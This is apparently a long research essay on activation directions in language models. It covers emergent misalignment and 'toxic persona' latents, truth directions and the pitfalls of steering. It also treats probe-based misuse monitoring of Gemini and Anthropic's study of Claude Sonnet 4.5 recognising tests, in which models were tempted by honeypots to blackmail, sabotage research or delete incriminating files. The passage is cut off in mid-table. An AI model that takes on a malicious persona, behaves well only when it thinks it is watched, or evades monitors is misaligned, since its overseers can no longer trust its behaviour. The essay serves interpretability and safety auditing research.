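Wang and colleagues looked for such a character using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base version. They measured how active each latent was on the 44 prompts before and after the bad training, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They then steered GPT-4o with each of these, adjusting the strength so that at most 10% of its replies were incoherent. The study focused on the ten latents that most strongly produced misalignment.

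The "toxic persona" latent had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was strongly active when users gave a model a persona to get around its rules. Adding the latent's direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in the latent's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

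The latent was already noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. A latent can therefore show a change in a model before a behavioural test does, although in this case the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

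Wang and colleagues largely reversed the misalignment by retraining the insecure-code model on a little good data, using 35 training steps with four examples each. Retraining on secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and retraining on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But on a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours did not fully return to normal even after 180 steps, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

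### Is there one misaligned persona?

The toxic persona passes both halves of the mediation test, but so do other latents among the ten. Six of them relate to sarcasm, satire or similar styles. Their directions are more alike than those of random latents, but they are distinct and have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona led the model to recommend more crimes without making it less accurate about facts, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire made it give more wrong answers. The fine-tuned models had different mixtures of bad behaviours, none of which matched the effects of any single latent.

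Steering with the toxic persona latent also produced a comically evil character. The steering may simply have been too strong, just as a trait vector applied too strongly can turn slightly unethical advice into gleeful cruelty. Or the latent may represent a stereotype from fiction that only partly overlaps with what the model learned from bad advice. Either way, the steered model is a poor guide to how a model with more realistic bad motives would behave.

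Training on bad advice also weakened a latent linked to the assistant persona. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the latents whose activity had fallen most. The one that fell furthest is active at the start of every assistant reply and on text that explains things in a neutral tone. Restoring this "assistant persona" latent brought misalignment below 1% in all the fine-tuned models, with less than 1% of replies incoherent. But many of the latents that best restored alignment caused only limited misalignment when the researchers subtracted them from the original model.

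This asymmetry is hard to explain with a single axis from a good assistant to an evil one. It is easier to explain as two separate changes, in which the assistant persona weakens and a malicious one strengthens. Lu and colleagues' results also suggest this, because steering away from the assistant mostly produced economist and mystic personas rather than villains.

There is also evidence for a single direction. According to Wang and colleagues, a parallel study by Soligo and others took the difference between a model's mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models behave better. This is compatible with evidence for several directions, because the single direction may combine separate ones for cruelty, sarcasm and a desire for power, just as a general sycophancy vector can combine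 directions for flattery and false agreement.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared such directions in Qwen2.5 models trained on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The four kinds of training gave largely distinct directions, with the most overlap between code and medicine. Directions computed from separate halves of the same data agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.98, so noise doesn't explain the differences. The paper concludes that the persona is a subspace with a shared part and parts specific to each kind of training. The specific parts might partly reflect subject matter, if a model trained on bad medical advice tends to be malicious about medicine.

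*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also argues for a subspace, one that exists before the training that causes misalignment. When the researchers projected it out completely during training, the misalignment did not return in a second pass through the data. Another group tested a milder method, a penalty on misalignment latents, which had stopped working by the second pass. A model can apparently learn the same behaviour in other ways if researchers only discourage the main one.

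### Replications in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated much of OpenAI's analysis in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Models trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers gave misaligned replies 17% to 35% of the time, while those trained on good answers in the same subjects almost never did. As in GPT-4o, training on the harmful answers strengthened latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened latents for refusal and the assistant's identity.

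The researchers started with the 200 latents that bad training had strengthened most in each model and picked about 30 promising ones by reading descriptions of what each represents. A fifth of these caused misalignment when used for steering. The most effective was a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, which produced misaligned replies 62% of the time, compared with 35% for the worst fine-tuned version of that model. In three models, the researchers also tried latents chosen at random from the same 200, and these had almost no effect. What a latent represents therefore predicted its effect much better than how much training had strengthened it.

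These results fit the single-direction account less well. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest latents produced three kinds of misalignment in response to the same prompt: a wish to be worshipped, rigid rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation. The latents that best induced misalignment were not always the ones that best removed it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the top latent did not restore alignment across the three subjects, so it passed only half of the mediation test. Subtracting a different Gemma 2 latent, the one for the wish to be worshipped, cut misalignment to about 1%.

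Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text on which the harmful latents were most active, and mostly found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but it worked when a language model had turned the same content into questions and answers. The researchers suggest that the format or the machine-written phrasing matters. One possible reason is that a model learns about its own character from villainous answers in the assistant's place, but not from stories about villains.

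### Does bad training damage the ability to play characters?

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent, as well as changing which character it plays. The accounts so far assume that the characters themselves stay intact. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, on either insecure or secure code. Each model then answered 30 questions about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. It answered each question ten times as each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide in the Himalayas.

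Fine-tuning on insecure code made the answers more extreme. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after secure code. The measure of how consistent the answers were fell by 75% on average after insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after secure code, so most of this loss comes from fine-tuning in general. Large gaps between ratings for the same character and question were much more common after insecure code, though. The insecure version of GPT-4o gave ratings at least four points apart in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with 2 for the secure version and none for the original.

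These changes don't look like general incompetence, since none of the four models became detectably less accurate on a general-knowledge test. They also don't look like a simple switch to an evil character. The original models rated care and fairness low when playing toxic characters, but the insecure models still rated both highly when given no role.

Costa and Vicente also looked for a collapse in the activations of Qwen3-235B, using 1,000 characters. They measured the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the differences between characters effectively occupy. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, the ratio is

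(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If two components each have a variance of 4, the ratio is 64/32 = 2. Variances of 7 and 1 have the same total, but the ratio is 64/50 = 1.28 because most of the variation lies along one direction. Moving every character by the same amount leaves the ratio unchanged, so a uniform shift towards evil can't explain a fall in the ratio.

After training on insecure code, the ratio in the final layer was 10.5% lower than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two kinds of training differed by only half a percentage point. With one training run for each, this is weak evidence of a collapse. The behavioural results also make it unclear what "collapse" means, because the average answers of different characters moved further apart.

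I think a change of character remains the better explanation for the malice itself. If the main cause were widespread damage to the model's representations of characters, I wouldn't expect subtracting one direction, or training on 140 good examples, to undo the malice. But the damage could be a separate effect that remains after the malice is gone. Researchers could test this by realigning a model with a small amount of good data and repeating the questionnaires. If its ratings were still extreme and inconsistent, the two effects would be separable.

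## Is the simplicity in the model or in the method?

Both the model and the method contribute to the simplicity. Models represent many concepts along directions, and there is a plausible account of how training produces one for truth. But the usual methods return a single direction whether or not the model uses one, and steering can work for reasons that have little connection to how the model normally behaves. The evidence that the simplicity is in the model is therefore stronger for reading concepts from activations than for steering.

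### Why training might produce directions

A model's final step makes it easy to represent a concept as a direction. This step scores each token with a weighted sum of the entries of the last activation, and the difference between two tokens' scores determines their relative odds. Suppose that in formal writing "purchase" becomes more likely relative to "buy", and "assist" relative to "help". If each shift is about the same in every formal text, the model can produce them all by adding one fixed vector to the activation. Earlier layers also take weighted sums of the residual stream, so they can easily use a concept that lies along a direction.

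This argument doesn't explain why a model would have a direction for truth, since no particular token becomes more likely just because the text so far is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the direction arises because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second better.

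One test of this pattern used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as true or false. About 2.1% of the events were labelled "false". If these labels were scattered at random, both events in a pair would be false 0.044% of the time, but the rate for pairs from the same article was 0.09%. This is weak support, because such labels usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an event can be labelled "false" when the article accurately reports that it did not happen.

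The researchers then trained very small models on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as France, Paris, Churchill, British. In a share *ρ* of the sequences, both attributes were correct. In the rest, both were random. A model that works out from the first pair which kind of sequence it is reading can predict the last token better. With very many possible attributes, the average gain in bits is

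H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The gain is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even the smaller gain was enough for the models to learn a truth direction.

A single layer can compute whether a statement is true by comparing the attribute it has memorised for a subject with the one in the text. A simplified version uses a vector of three numbers. The first stands for Paris, the second for Rome, and the third is always 1. The layer adds 1 to the entry for the memorised capital and subtracts 1 from the entry for the capital in the text. The model then rescales the vector to length one, much as real models rescale their activations.

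| Text | True? | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | Yes | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Italy, Rome | Yes | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| France, Rome | No | (1, −1, 1) | (0.58, −0.58, 0.58) |
| Italy, Paris | No | (−1, 1, 1) | (−0.58, 0.58, 0.58) |

Before rescaling, no direction separates true from false, because the vector for true statements lies halfway between the two false ones, so its score along any direction is also halfway between theirs. After rescaling, the third entry is 1 for true statements and 0.58 for false ones, because the mismatch made the false vectors longer and rescaling shrank everything else in them. In the trained models, this shrinking also weakens the memorised answer for the next subject, so the models become less confident after a false statement.

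The models memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training data, but the truth direction appeared only after about 7,500. Small models trained on simple English sentences about facts, such as where someone works, also memorised the facts before the truth direction appeared. The direction still appeared when 99.9% of the sequences were true, but not when all of them were.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B. Putting false sentences rather than true ones before a factual prompt made the correct answer up to about 4.6 times less likely, and adding the truth direction tended to make it more likely again. The first result fits their hypothesis, but a model that only imitates the pattern of its context would also produce it. They describe their mechanism as one possible route to a truth direction, probably not the only one. In the toy model, the "true" attribute is the one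 that occurs most often with a subject, so the mechanism would produce a direction for common claims as readily as for true ones.

### Persona vectors before post-training

Persona vectors can appear very early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* followed vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour through 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and earlier checkpoints could not write coherently enough for the method to work. The evil vector was close to full strength after about 12 billion tokens, but the humour vector had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Results were similar in Apertus 8B, except that most of its evil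 vectors from pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version.

Post-training may reuse such features because strengthening a feature that already affects the output is easier than building a new one. Suppose a feature changes the reply by *u* × *w*, where *u* is how strongly the prompt activates the feature and *w* is how strongly the feature affects the text. If pretraining produced a politeness feature with *w* = 2, raising *u* by 0.1 changes the reply by 0.2. For an unused direction with *w* = 0.01, the same increase changes it by 0.001. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would improve the result, so at first it mostly strengthens the existing feature. A behaviour could therefore depend on one direction because that direction already existed before post-training. This could include refusal, since people often decline requests in ordinary text,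 but the study did not trace refusal.

The study computed its vectors as differences in means, which shows that a usable direction exists at each stage, but not that it is the only one. Transfer to new material is better evidence that the simplicity is in the models. A difference in means always produces a vector, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that a direction from Thai requests will control refusal in German, or that one from number comparisons will separate true Spanish translations from false ones. For that to happen, the two kinds of text must share some structure inside the model.

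### One direction from two clusters

A difference in means returns one direction however the activations are arranged. Suppose half of a model's refusals occur because the request is harmful and half because it is beyond the model's abilities.

| Requests | Activation | Score along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Refused as harmful | (5, 1) | 1 |
| Refused as beyond the model's abilities | (−5, 1) | 1 |

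The average refusal is (0, 1), so the difference in means points straight up. This direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.20 with each cluster, yet it separates refused from answered requests perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If the model refuses whenever the first number is far from zero, whether positive or negative, adding or ablating this direction will not change which requests it refuses.

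A researcher can detect this problem by measuring the cosine between the activation difference for each pair of examples and the average difference. In the example every cosine is 0.20, whereas for a single tight cluster they would all be close to 1. Braun measured this on his 36 sets of questions and found that steering was more reliable where the individual differences agreed better with their average. He concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation to how the model represents a behaviour. His evidence is a correlation in one model, but the check requires almost no extra work.

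### What a yes-or-no score hides

Scores can make a behaviour look simpler than it is. For instance, eleven directions all made Gemma refuse, but the reasons in its refusals differed. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) found a similar problem in models that abandon correct answers under pressure. The study asked Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B trivia questions, then pushed back in one of four ways, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that the answer was upsetting.

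Llama and Qwen switched from a correct answer to a wrong one about equally often, in 43.1% and 41.8% of conversations. Llama withdrew its correct answer without giving another in 8.2% of conversations, compared with 1.4% for Qwen. Counting both behaviours as dropped answers makes Llama seem much less stable, at 51.4% against Qwen's 43.2%, but most of that gap comes from the withdrawals. A direction computed from all dropped answers would mix the two behaviours in different proportions in each model.

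Automatic scoring added another error. Checking only whether a reply contained the correct answer missed many cases where the model gave way, because a model may mention the correct answer while rejecting it, as in "it's not Mars, it's Venus" when the answer is Mars. Compared with a language model that judged which answer each reply settled on, this check underestimated how often the models gave way by about 18 percentage points in Qwen and 24 in Llama.

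### Luck and overly strong steering

Choosing the best of many candidate directions makes that direction look more effective than it is. Suppose 160 directions each suppress refusal on exactly half of all requests, and a researcher tests each one on 32 requests. By chance, the measured rates will typically differ from 50% by about 9 percentage points. If the candidates are independent, the best will score a little over 70%, although it is no better than the rest. In practice, candidates from neighbouring layers are similar, which reduces this effect. Arditi and colleagues removed it by testing their chosen directions on new requests.

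Strong steering creates a different problem by pushing activations outside their normal range. Suppose harmless requests score between 0 and 3 along a direction, and harmful ones between 7 and 10. Adding 7 moves the harmless requests into the harmful range. Adding 30 gives them scores that no ordinary prompt produces, and the later layers weren't trained to handle such activations. The model might then refuse because the unfamiliar activations disrupt it, even if the direction doesn't normally control refusal. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of steering methods, found that stronger steering always made models follow their instructions less well.

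### Pathways that the model does not normally use

An intervention can also succeed by activating a pathway that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda studied activation patching in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). This method copies an activation, or its component along one direction, from one run of a model into another. If the model then behaves as it did in the first run, the copied part seems to carry the relevant information.

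Suppose one prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and has the activation (4, 0), and another is about the Colosseum and has (0, 0). The first number distinguishes the landmarks, but no later layer uses it. The second number is the same for both, although later layers would answer "Paris" if it rose to 2. Now suppose a researcher copies the component along (0.71, 0.71) from the first prompt into the second. The two scores are 2.83 and 0, so the second activation becomes

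(0, 0) + 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) = (2, 2)

The second number is now 2, so the model answers "Paris". The direction only combines a number that doesn't affect the model's answer with one that is normally constant, even though it seems to represent the city.

Testing removal as well may not expose the mistake. Ablating the same direction from (4, 0) leaves (2, −2). This also changes the second number, which could suppress the answer "Paris". A direction can therefore pass both halves of the mediation test without being part of the model's normal mechanism.

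Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in two real tasks, recalling facts and working out which person in a sentence receives something. In the second task, a direction inside one layer seemed to carry information about the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed little. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute this interpretation.

The illusion occurred in the hidden activations of the step that processes each token separately. This step converts a hidden vector into one with fewer dimensions before adding it to the residual stream, so many directions in the hidden vector have no effect on the step's output. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. If they are right, most findings about refusal, truth and personas are less likely to be affected, because they come from the residual stream, though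 they still could be.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the landmark example, copying the whole activation would reveal the mistake. The Colosseum activation would become (4, 0), the second number would stay at 0, and the answer would not change. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) recommends this comparison for every direction found by training. Copying the whole activation involves no training, so it measures only what the model itself computes at that point.

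Trained directions often have a larger effect than the whole activation that contains them. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, a direction trained to reverse the verdict on a film review moved the answer three times as far as the whole activation did. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole has an effect of 1 and the direction an effect of 3, the rest of the activation must have an effect of −2. The trained direction therefore has a larger effect because it leaves out the part of the activation that counteracts it, which doesn't mean that it represents the concept more purely.

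Most of the excess came from the training objective. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the model's normal effect instead of rewarding the largest one, the effect at the last layer fell close to normal across 14 models. A difference in means is less prone to this problem because it is calculated without using the effect on the output. But keeping whichever candidate steers best again favors large effects to some degree. Steering can also apply a direction at any strength, whereas patching copies a value that the model produced on a real prompt.

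### Steering across inputs

A good average effect can hide failures on many inputs. If steering shifts the score for a behaviour by +3 on 60% of inputs and by −2 on the other 40%, the average is +1. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on individual inputs from 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, using chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They steered at seven strengths for each question and measured how quickly the odds of the intended answer rose with strength.

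The effect of steering varied widely within every dataset, and in several, almost half the questions moved the wrong way. Some datasets had two separate groups of questions, and steering pushed one group in the wrong direction. We would expect this if a vector averages over distinct cases, as in the two-cluster example, but Tan and colleagues did not establish that as the cause.

One source of the variation was the label on the intended answer. On some datasets, steering worked better when that label was "A", and on others when it was "B". The labels "Yes" and "No" had a similar effect. This happened even though the training examples contained each label equally often. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked when the instructions changed, but less well on average, especially in Qwen.

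### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues compared methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each method had to detect a concept in text and make the model include it in a reply to an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which is 0 if any of the three is 0. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half the instructions and tested it on the other half.

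| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| One SAE latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Counting words detected the concepts almost as well as methods that use the model's activations, so most of these concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary. The detection scores are therefore weaker support than they seem for the view that models represent hundreds of concepts along directions. The concepts are also a weak test of directions for truth or deception, which researchers try to separate from wording.

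For steering, the difference in means scored far below prompting and fine-tuning. The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference in means did but steered even worse. Similarly, general truth directions can identify true statements without improving a model's answers. However, ReFT-r1, which also uses a single direction, scored more than twice as high as the difference in means. The difference in means therefore scored low partly because it did not find the best direction, and its low score does not prove that no single direction works.

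*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that SAE latents come close to LoRA on this benchmark if researchers use labelled examples to select and describe them. The original comparison mostly relied on automatic descriptions of the latents, which often missed more abstract concepts. A poor choice of direction can therefore make a model look less steerable than it is, while choosing the best candidate can make it look more steerable than it is.

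### A capitulation direction that disappeared

Aamir and Bin Adil also searched for a direction that predicts whether a model will give up a correct answer. They recorded activations just before the second reply and compared cases where the model switched to a wrong answer with cases where it kept the right one. To keep the topic from affecting the result, they computed a difference for each question separately, then averaged the differences.

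In a small pilot on Qwen, a direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the examples used to compute it, but only 0.53, close to chance, on questions the researchers had left out. The pilot used 52 conversations, while each activation had 1,536 entries. Each example is part of its own group's average, so it tends to score higher along a direction that points towards that average. With many more dimensions than examples, this can separate even groups chosen at random. The AUROC on the original examples was roughly 0.7 to 0.8 at every layer, which should have raised suspicion.

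They then used a stricter protocol on more data:

1. They left out one question at a time, computed the direction from the others and scored every conversation about the missing question. Leaving out single conversations would not have been enough, because conversations about the same question are nearly identical.
2. They shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the analysis, to see what AUROC the method would give when there was nothing to find.
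3. They ran the same steps on a direction that certainly exists, which separates prompts with pushback from prompts without it.
4. They decided in advance that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 and a result more than two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

| AUROC | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| On the examples used to find the direction | 0.62 | 0.71 |
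| On questions left out | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Minimum to beat shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Minimum for a usable direction | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Control direction for pushback | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Neither model had a usable direction. Only Qwen's result was better than the results with shuffled labels, and the margin was small. That margin may be luck, because the reported result is the best from Qwen's 28 layers. The shuffled results average about 0.50, which suggests that they were not selected in a similar way.

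The perfect result for the control shows that the code worked, but it is weak evidence that the method could find a subtle direction. Pushback adds a whole sentence to the prompt, whereas the difference between giving way and holding firm could be small. A control of similar difficulty would make the negative result more convincing. The experiment also tested only two small models, at one token position, using a difference in means.

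Aamir and Bin Adil assumed that steering requires a readable direction, so they did not test whether intervening would change the models' answers. That requirement may be too strict. In Luikham's study of deception, the best steering vectors came from a token at which a probe predicted deception barely better than chance. Aamir and Bin Adil do show that small samples can produce a convincing direction where there is little or nothing to find. Their results don't refute the evidence for sycophantic agreement directions in larger models, which researchers also tested by steering.

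### Side effects on safety

A direction's name may describe only part of what it does. Tang and colleagues studied persona vectors added during training, and also measured how often the models answered harmful requests on three safety tests, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and XSTest. The hallucination vector greatly reduced harmful answers on HarmBench but did much less to prevent hallucination.

| Model | Harmful answers without the vector | Harmful answers with the strongest steering |
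|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Most of this change occurred under weaker steering, when the models still scored above 96% for hallucination. Training on hallucinated answers seems to have made the models much more willing to answer harmful requests, since the starting rates were high, compared with only 8%, 20% and 48% after training on sycophantic answers. The vector may have prevented much of this damage rather than adding new caution. Tang and colleagues did not try random vectors of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on this particular direction.

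The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. Depending on the test, it appeared to make a model safer, less safe or neither. In Llama, harmful answers rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on XSTest. In the larger Qwen model, harmful answers rose from 42% to 59% on XSTest and stayed at 48% on HarmBench, while the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%.

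Exam scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength changed, so standard checks did not reveal these changes. Each result comes from one training run, so the small changes from the sycophancy vector could be noise, but the drops with the hallucination vector are large and appear in all three models.

### Controls for a convincing claim

A high AUROC or a successful intervention is compatible with several explanations, and each control below tests one of them.

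| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Test the direction on new questions and topics | It fits only the examples used to find it |
| Repeat the whole search with shuffled labels, including the choice of layer | The best candidate was lucky |
| Look for a known direction that is about as hard to find | The method would have missed a real direction |
| Compare each pair's difference with the average difference | The direction averages over separate clusters |
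| Steer with random directions of the same length | Any disturbance would have the same effect |
| Copy the whole activation from another run | The direction works through an unusual pathway |
| Keep scores within the range of ordinary prompts | The model is reacting to abnormal activations |
| Report each input and each kind of outcome | The average hides failures or different behaviours |
| Measure refusal, accuracy and other traits | The direction also controls something else |

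Most of these controls need little extra work. Shuffling labels and comparing individual differences use activations already recorded, and random directions need only more runs of the same test. Copying whole activations is harder because the tokens of the two prompts have to line up. This is practical for short factual statements that differ in one word, but not for persona vectors, which average over long replies with different wording. For personas, random directions and tests of behaviour in new situations are more realistic.

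## What can an auditor learn from these directions?

An auditor is anyone who checks whether a model is safe to release or keep running. Activation directions can help an auditor monitor a model while people use it, compare it before and after training, and steer it during a test to see how it behaves when it is less likely to think it is being tested. Developers did all three in 2025 and 2026. The directions helped them find problems that deserve a closer look, but finding no problems this way is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

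### Monitoring requests to Gemini

Google DeepMind runs probes on user-facing versions of Gemini to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, in which the researchers tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe adds little to the cost of running the model because it uses activations the model computes anyway, whereas having a comparable language model read every request could double that cost. The researchers applied these probes only to users' requests and left the model's replies for later work.

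The table compares two probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers prompted to classify the same requests. The simple probe is linear and averages its scores over all tokens.

| Requests | Type of error | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | Wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, very long | Wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
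| Harmless questions about security | Wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe missed nearly all the attacks in very long prompts because it averages scores over the whole prompt. Suppose the 20 tokens of an attack score 10 each and all other tokens score −1. The average is 4.5 in a prompt of 40 tokens, but almost exactly −1 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so the attack scores 10 in both prompts.

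However, a long prompt has many more windows in which harmless text might score highly. A linear probe that took the maximum of a running average missed only 1.7% of the long attacks but wrongly flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts. In this study, then, the simplest version of a direction was not good enough for practical use. The selected probe kept both errors low, but it uses more than a single direction. It passes each activation through a small neural network and learns how much weight to give each token.

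Kramár and colleagues also combined the two approaches, using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. They warn that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### False alarms when bad responses are rare

A probe used as a monitor can be very accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of bad responses and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and 1 response in 10,000 is bad. In a million responses, 100 are bad, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the 10,094 alarms are real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095% for half of the alarms to be real.

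The AUROC does not reveal this problem because it stays the same whether bad responses are common or rare. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) argues that a good offline score does not show that an alarm is useful, and cites a critic model with an AUROC of 0.94 whose interventions could make a system less successful.

The same arithmetic applies to Gemini. If 100 in a million short requests were attacks, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and wrongly flag about 7,000 ordinary requests, so roughly 1 alarm in 78 would be real. Kramár and colleagues therefore count a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack when setting the threshold.

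The harm from these false alarms depends on what happens to flagged responses. Blocking 9,999 good responses would annoy many users, but sending all 10,094 flagged responses to a second check takes far less work than checking a million. If the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, it will flag about 90 bad responses and 100 good ones, few enough for people to read. The second check helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the probe.

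### What changed during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Auditors also want to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Asking the model is unreliable because, as *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out, a question such as "Does this look like a test?" itself suggests that the model is being tested. Auditors can avoid giving this hint by reading the model's activations instead.

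Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, reports an investigation of this kind. (A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model.) The researchers compared an early snapshot of the model with the final version on tests that tempt it to misbehave, for example by blackmailing someone or sabotaging research. They used an SAE to find the latents whose activity had risen most between the two. In one set of 100 prompts, which they call honeypots, the model might have a chance to delete incriminating files without leaving a record.

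Several of the ten latents that rose most on these tests relate to fakery and fiction: one is active on false statements and made-up terms, one on fiction, and one on machine-generated text. A latent for discussions of AI safety also rose. On the honeypots, the researchers measured activity on the prompts alone, so the latents could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested. Activity changed little on ordinary documents like those used in pretraining.

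Other latents suggested that the model had really improved. On the honeypots and similar tests, a latent for mystical and often harmful AI characters became less active, whereas the toxic persona latent had become more active when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on bad advice. On a sycophancy test, latents for factual explanations became more active, which fits the finding that the model had become less sycophantic.

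This kind of comparison still depends on human judgement. The same top-ten lists included latents for word fragments, document structure and JavaScript code, and the researchers picked out the ones that seemed relevant. An automated system wrote most of the descriptions of the latents.

Anthropic also made a comparison that needed no latents. The researchers exaggerated the difference between the new model's score for each possible next token and an older model's:

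amplified score = new + α × (new − old)

If the score for "test" rose from 1 to 2 during training, setting α to 1 raises it to 3. With this amplification, the model said more often that it was in a test, and sometimes said so earlier in its reply. This supports the finding from the latents by a different method. It also suggests that the model may have some tendency to recognise tests even when it doesn't say so.

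### Steering a model away from recognising a test

The researchers then checked whether these representations affected the model's behaviour. They chose 14 vectors that might represent being tested. Ten were SAE latents, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real. They steered the model away from each vector while it took the tests.

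| Test | Mentioned a test, without steering | Misaligned, without steering | Misaligned, with steering | Misaligned, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

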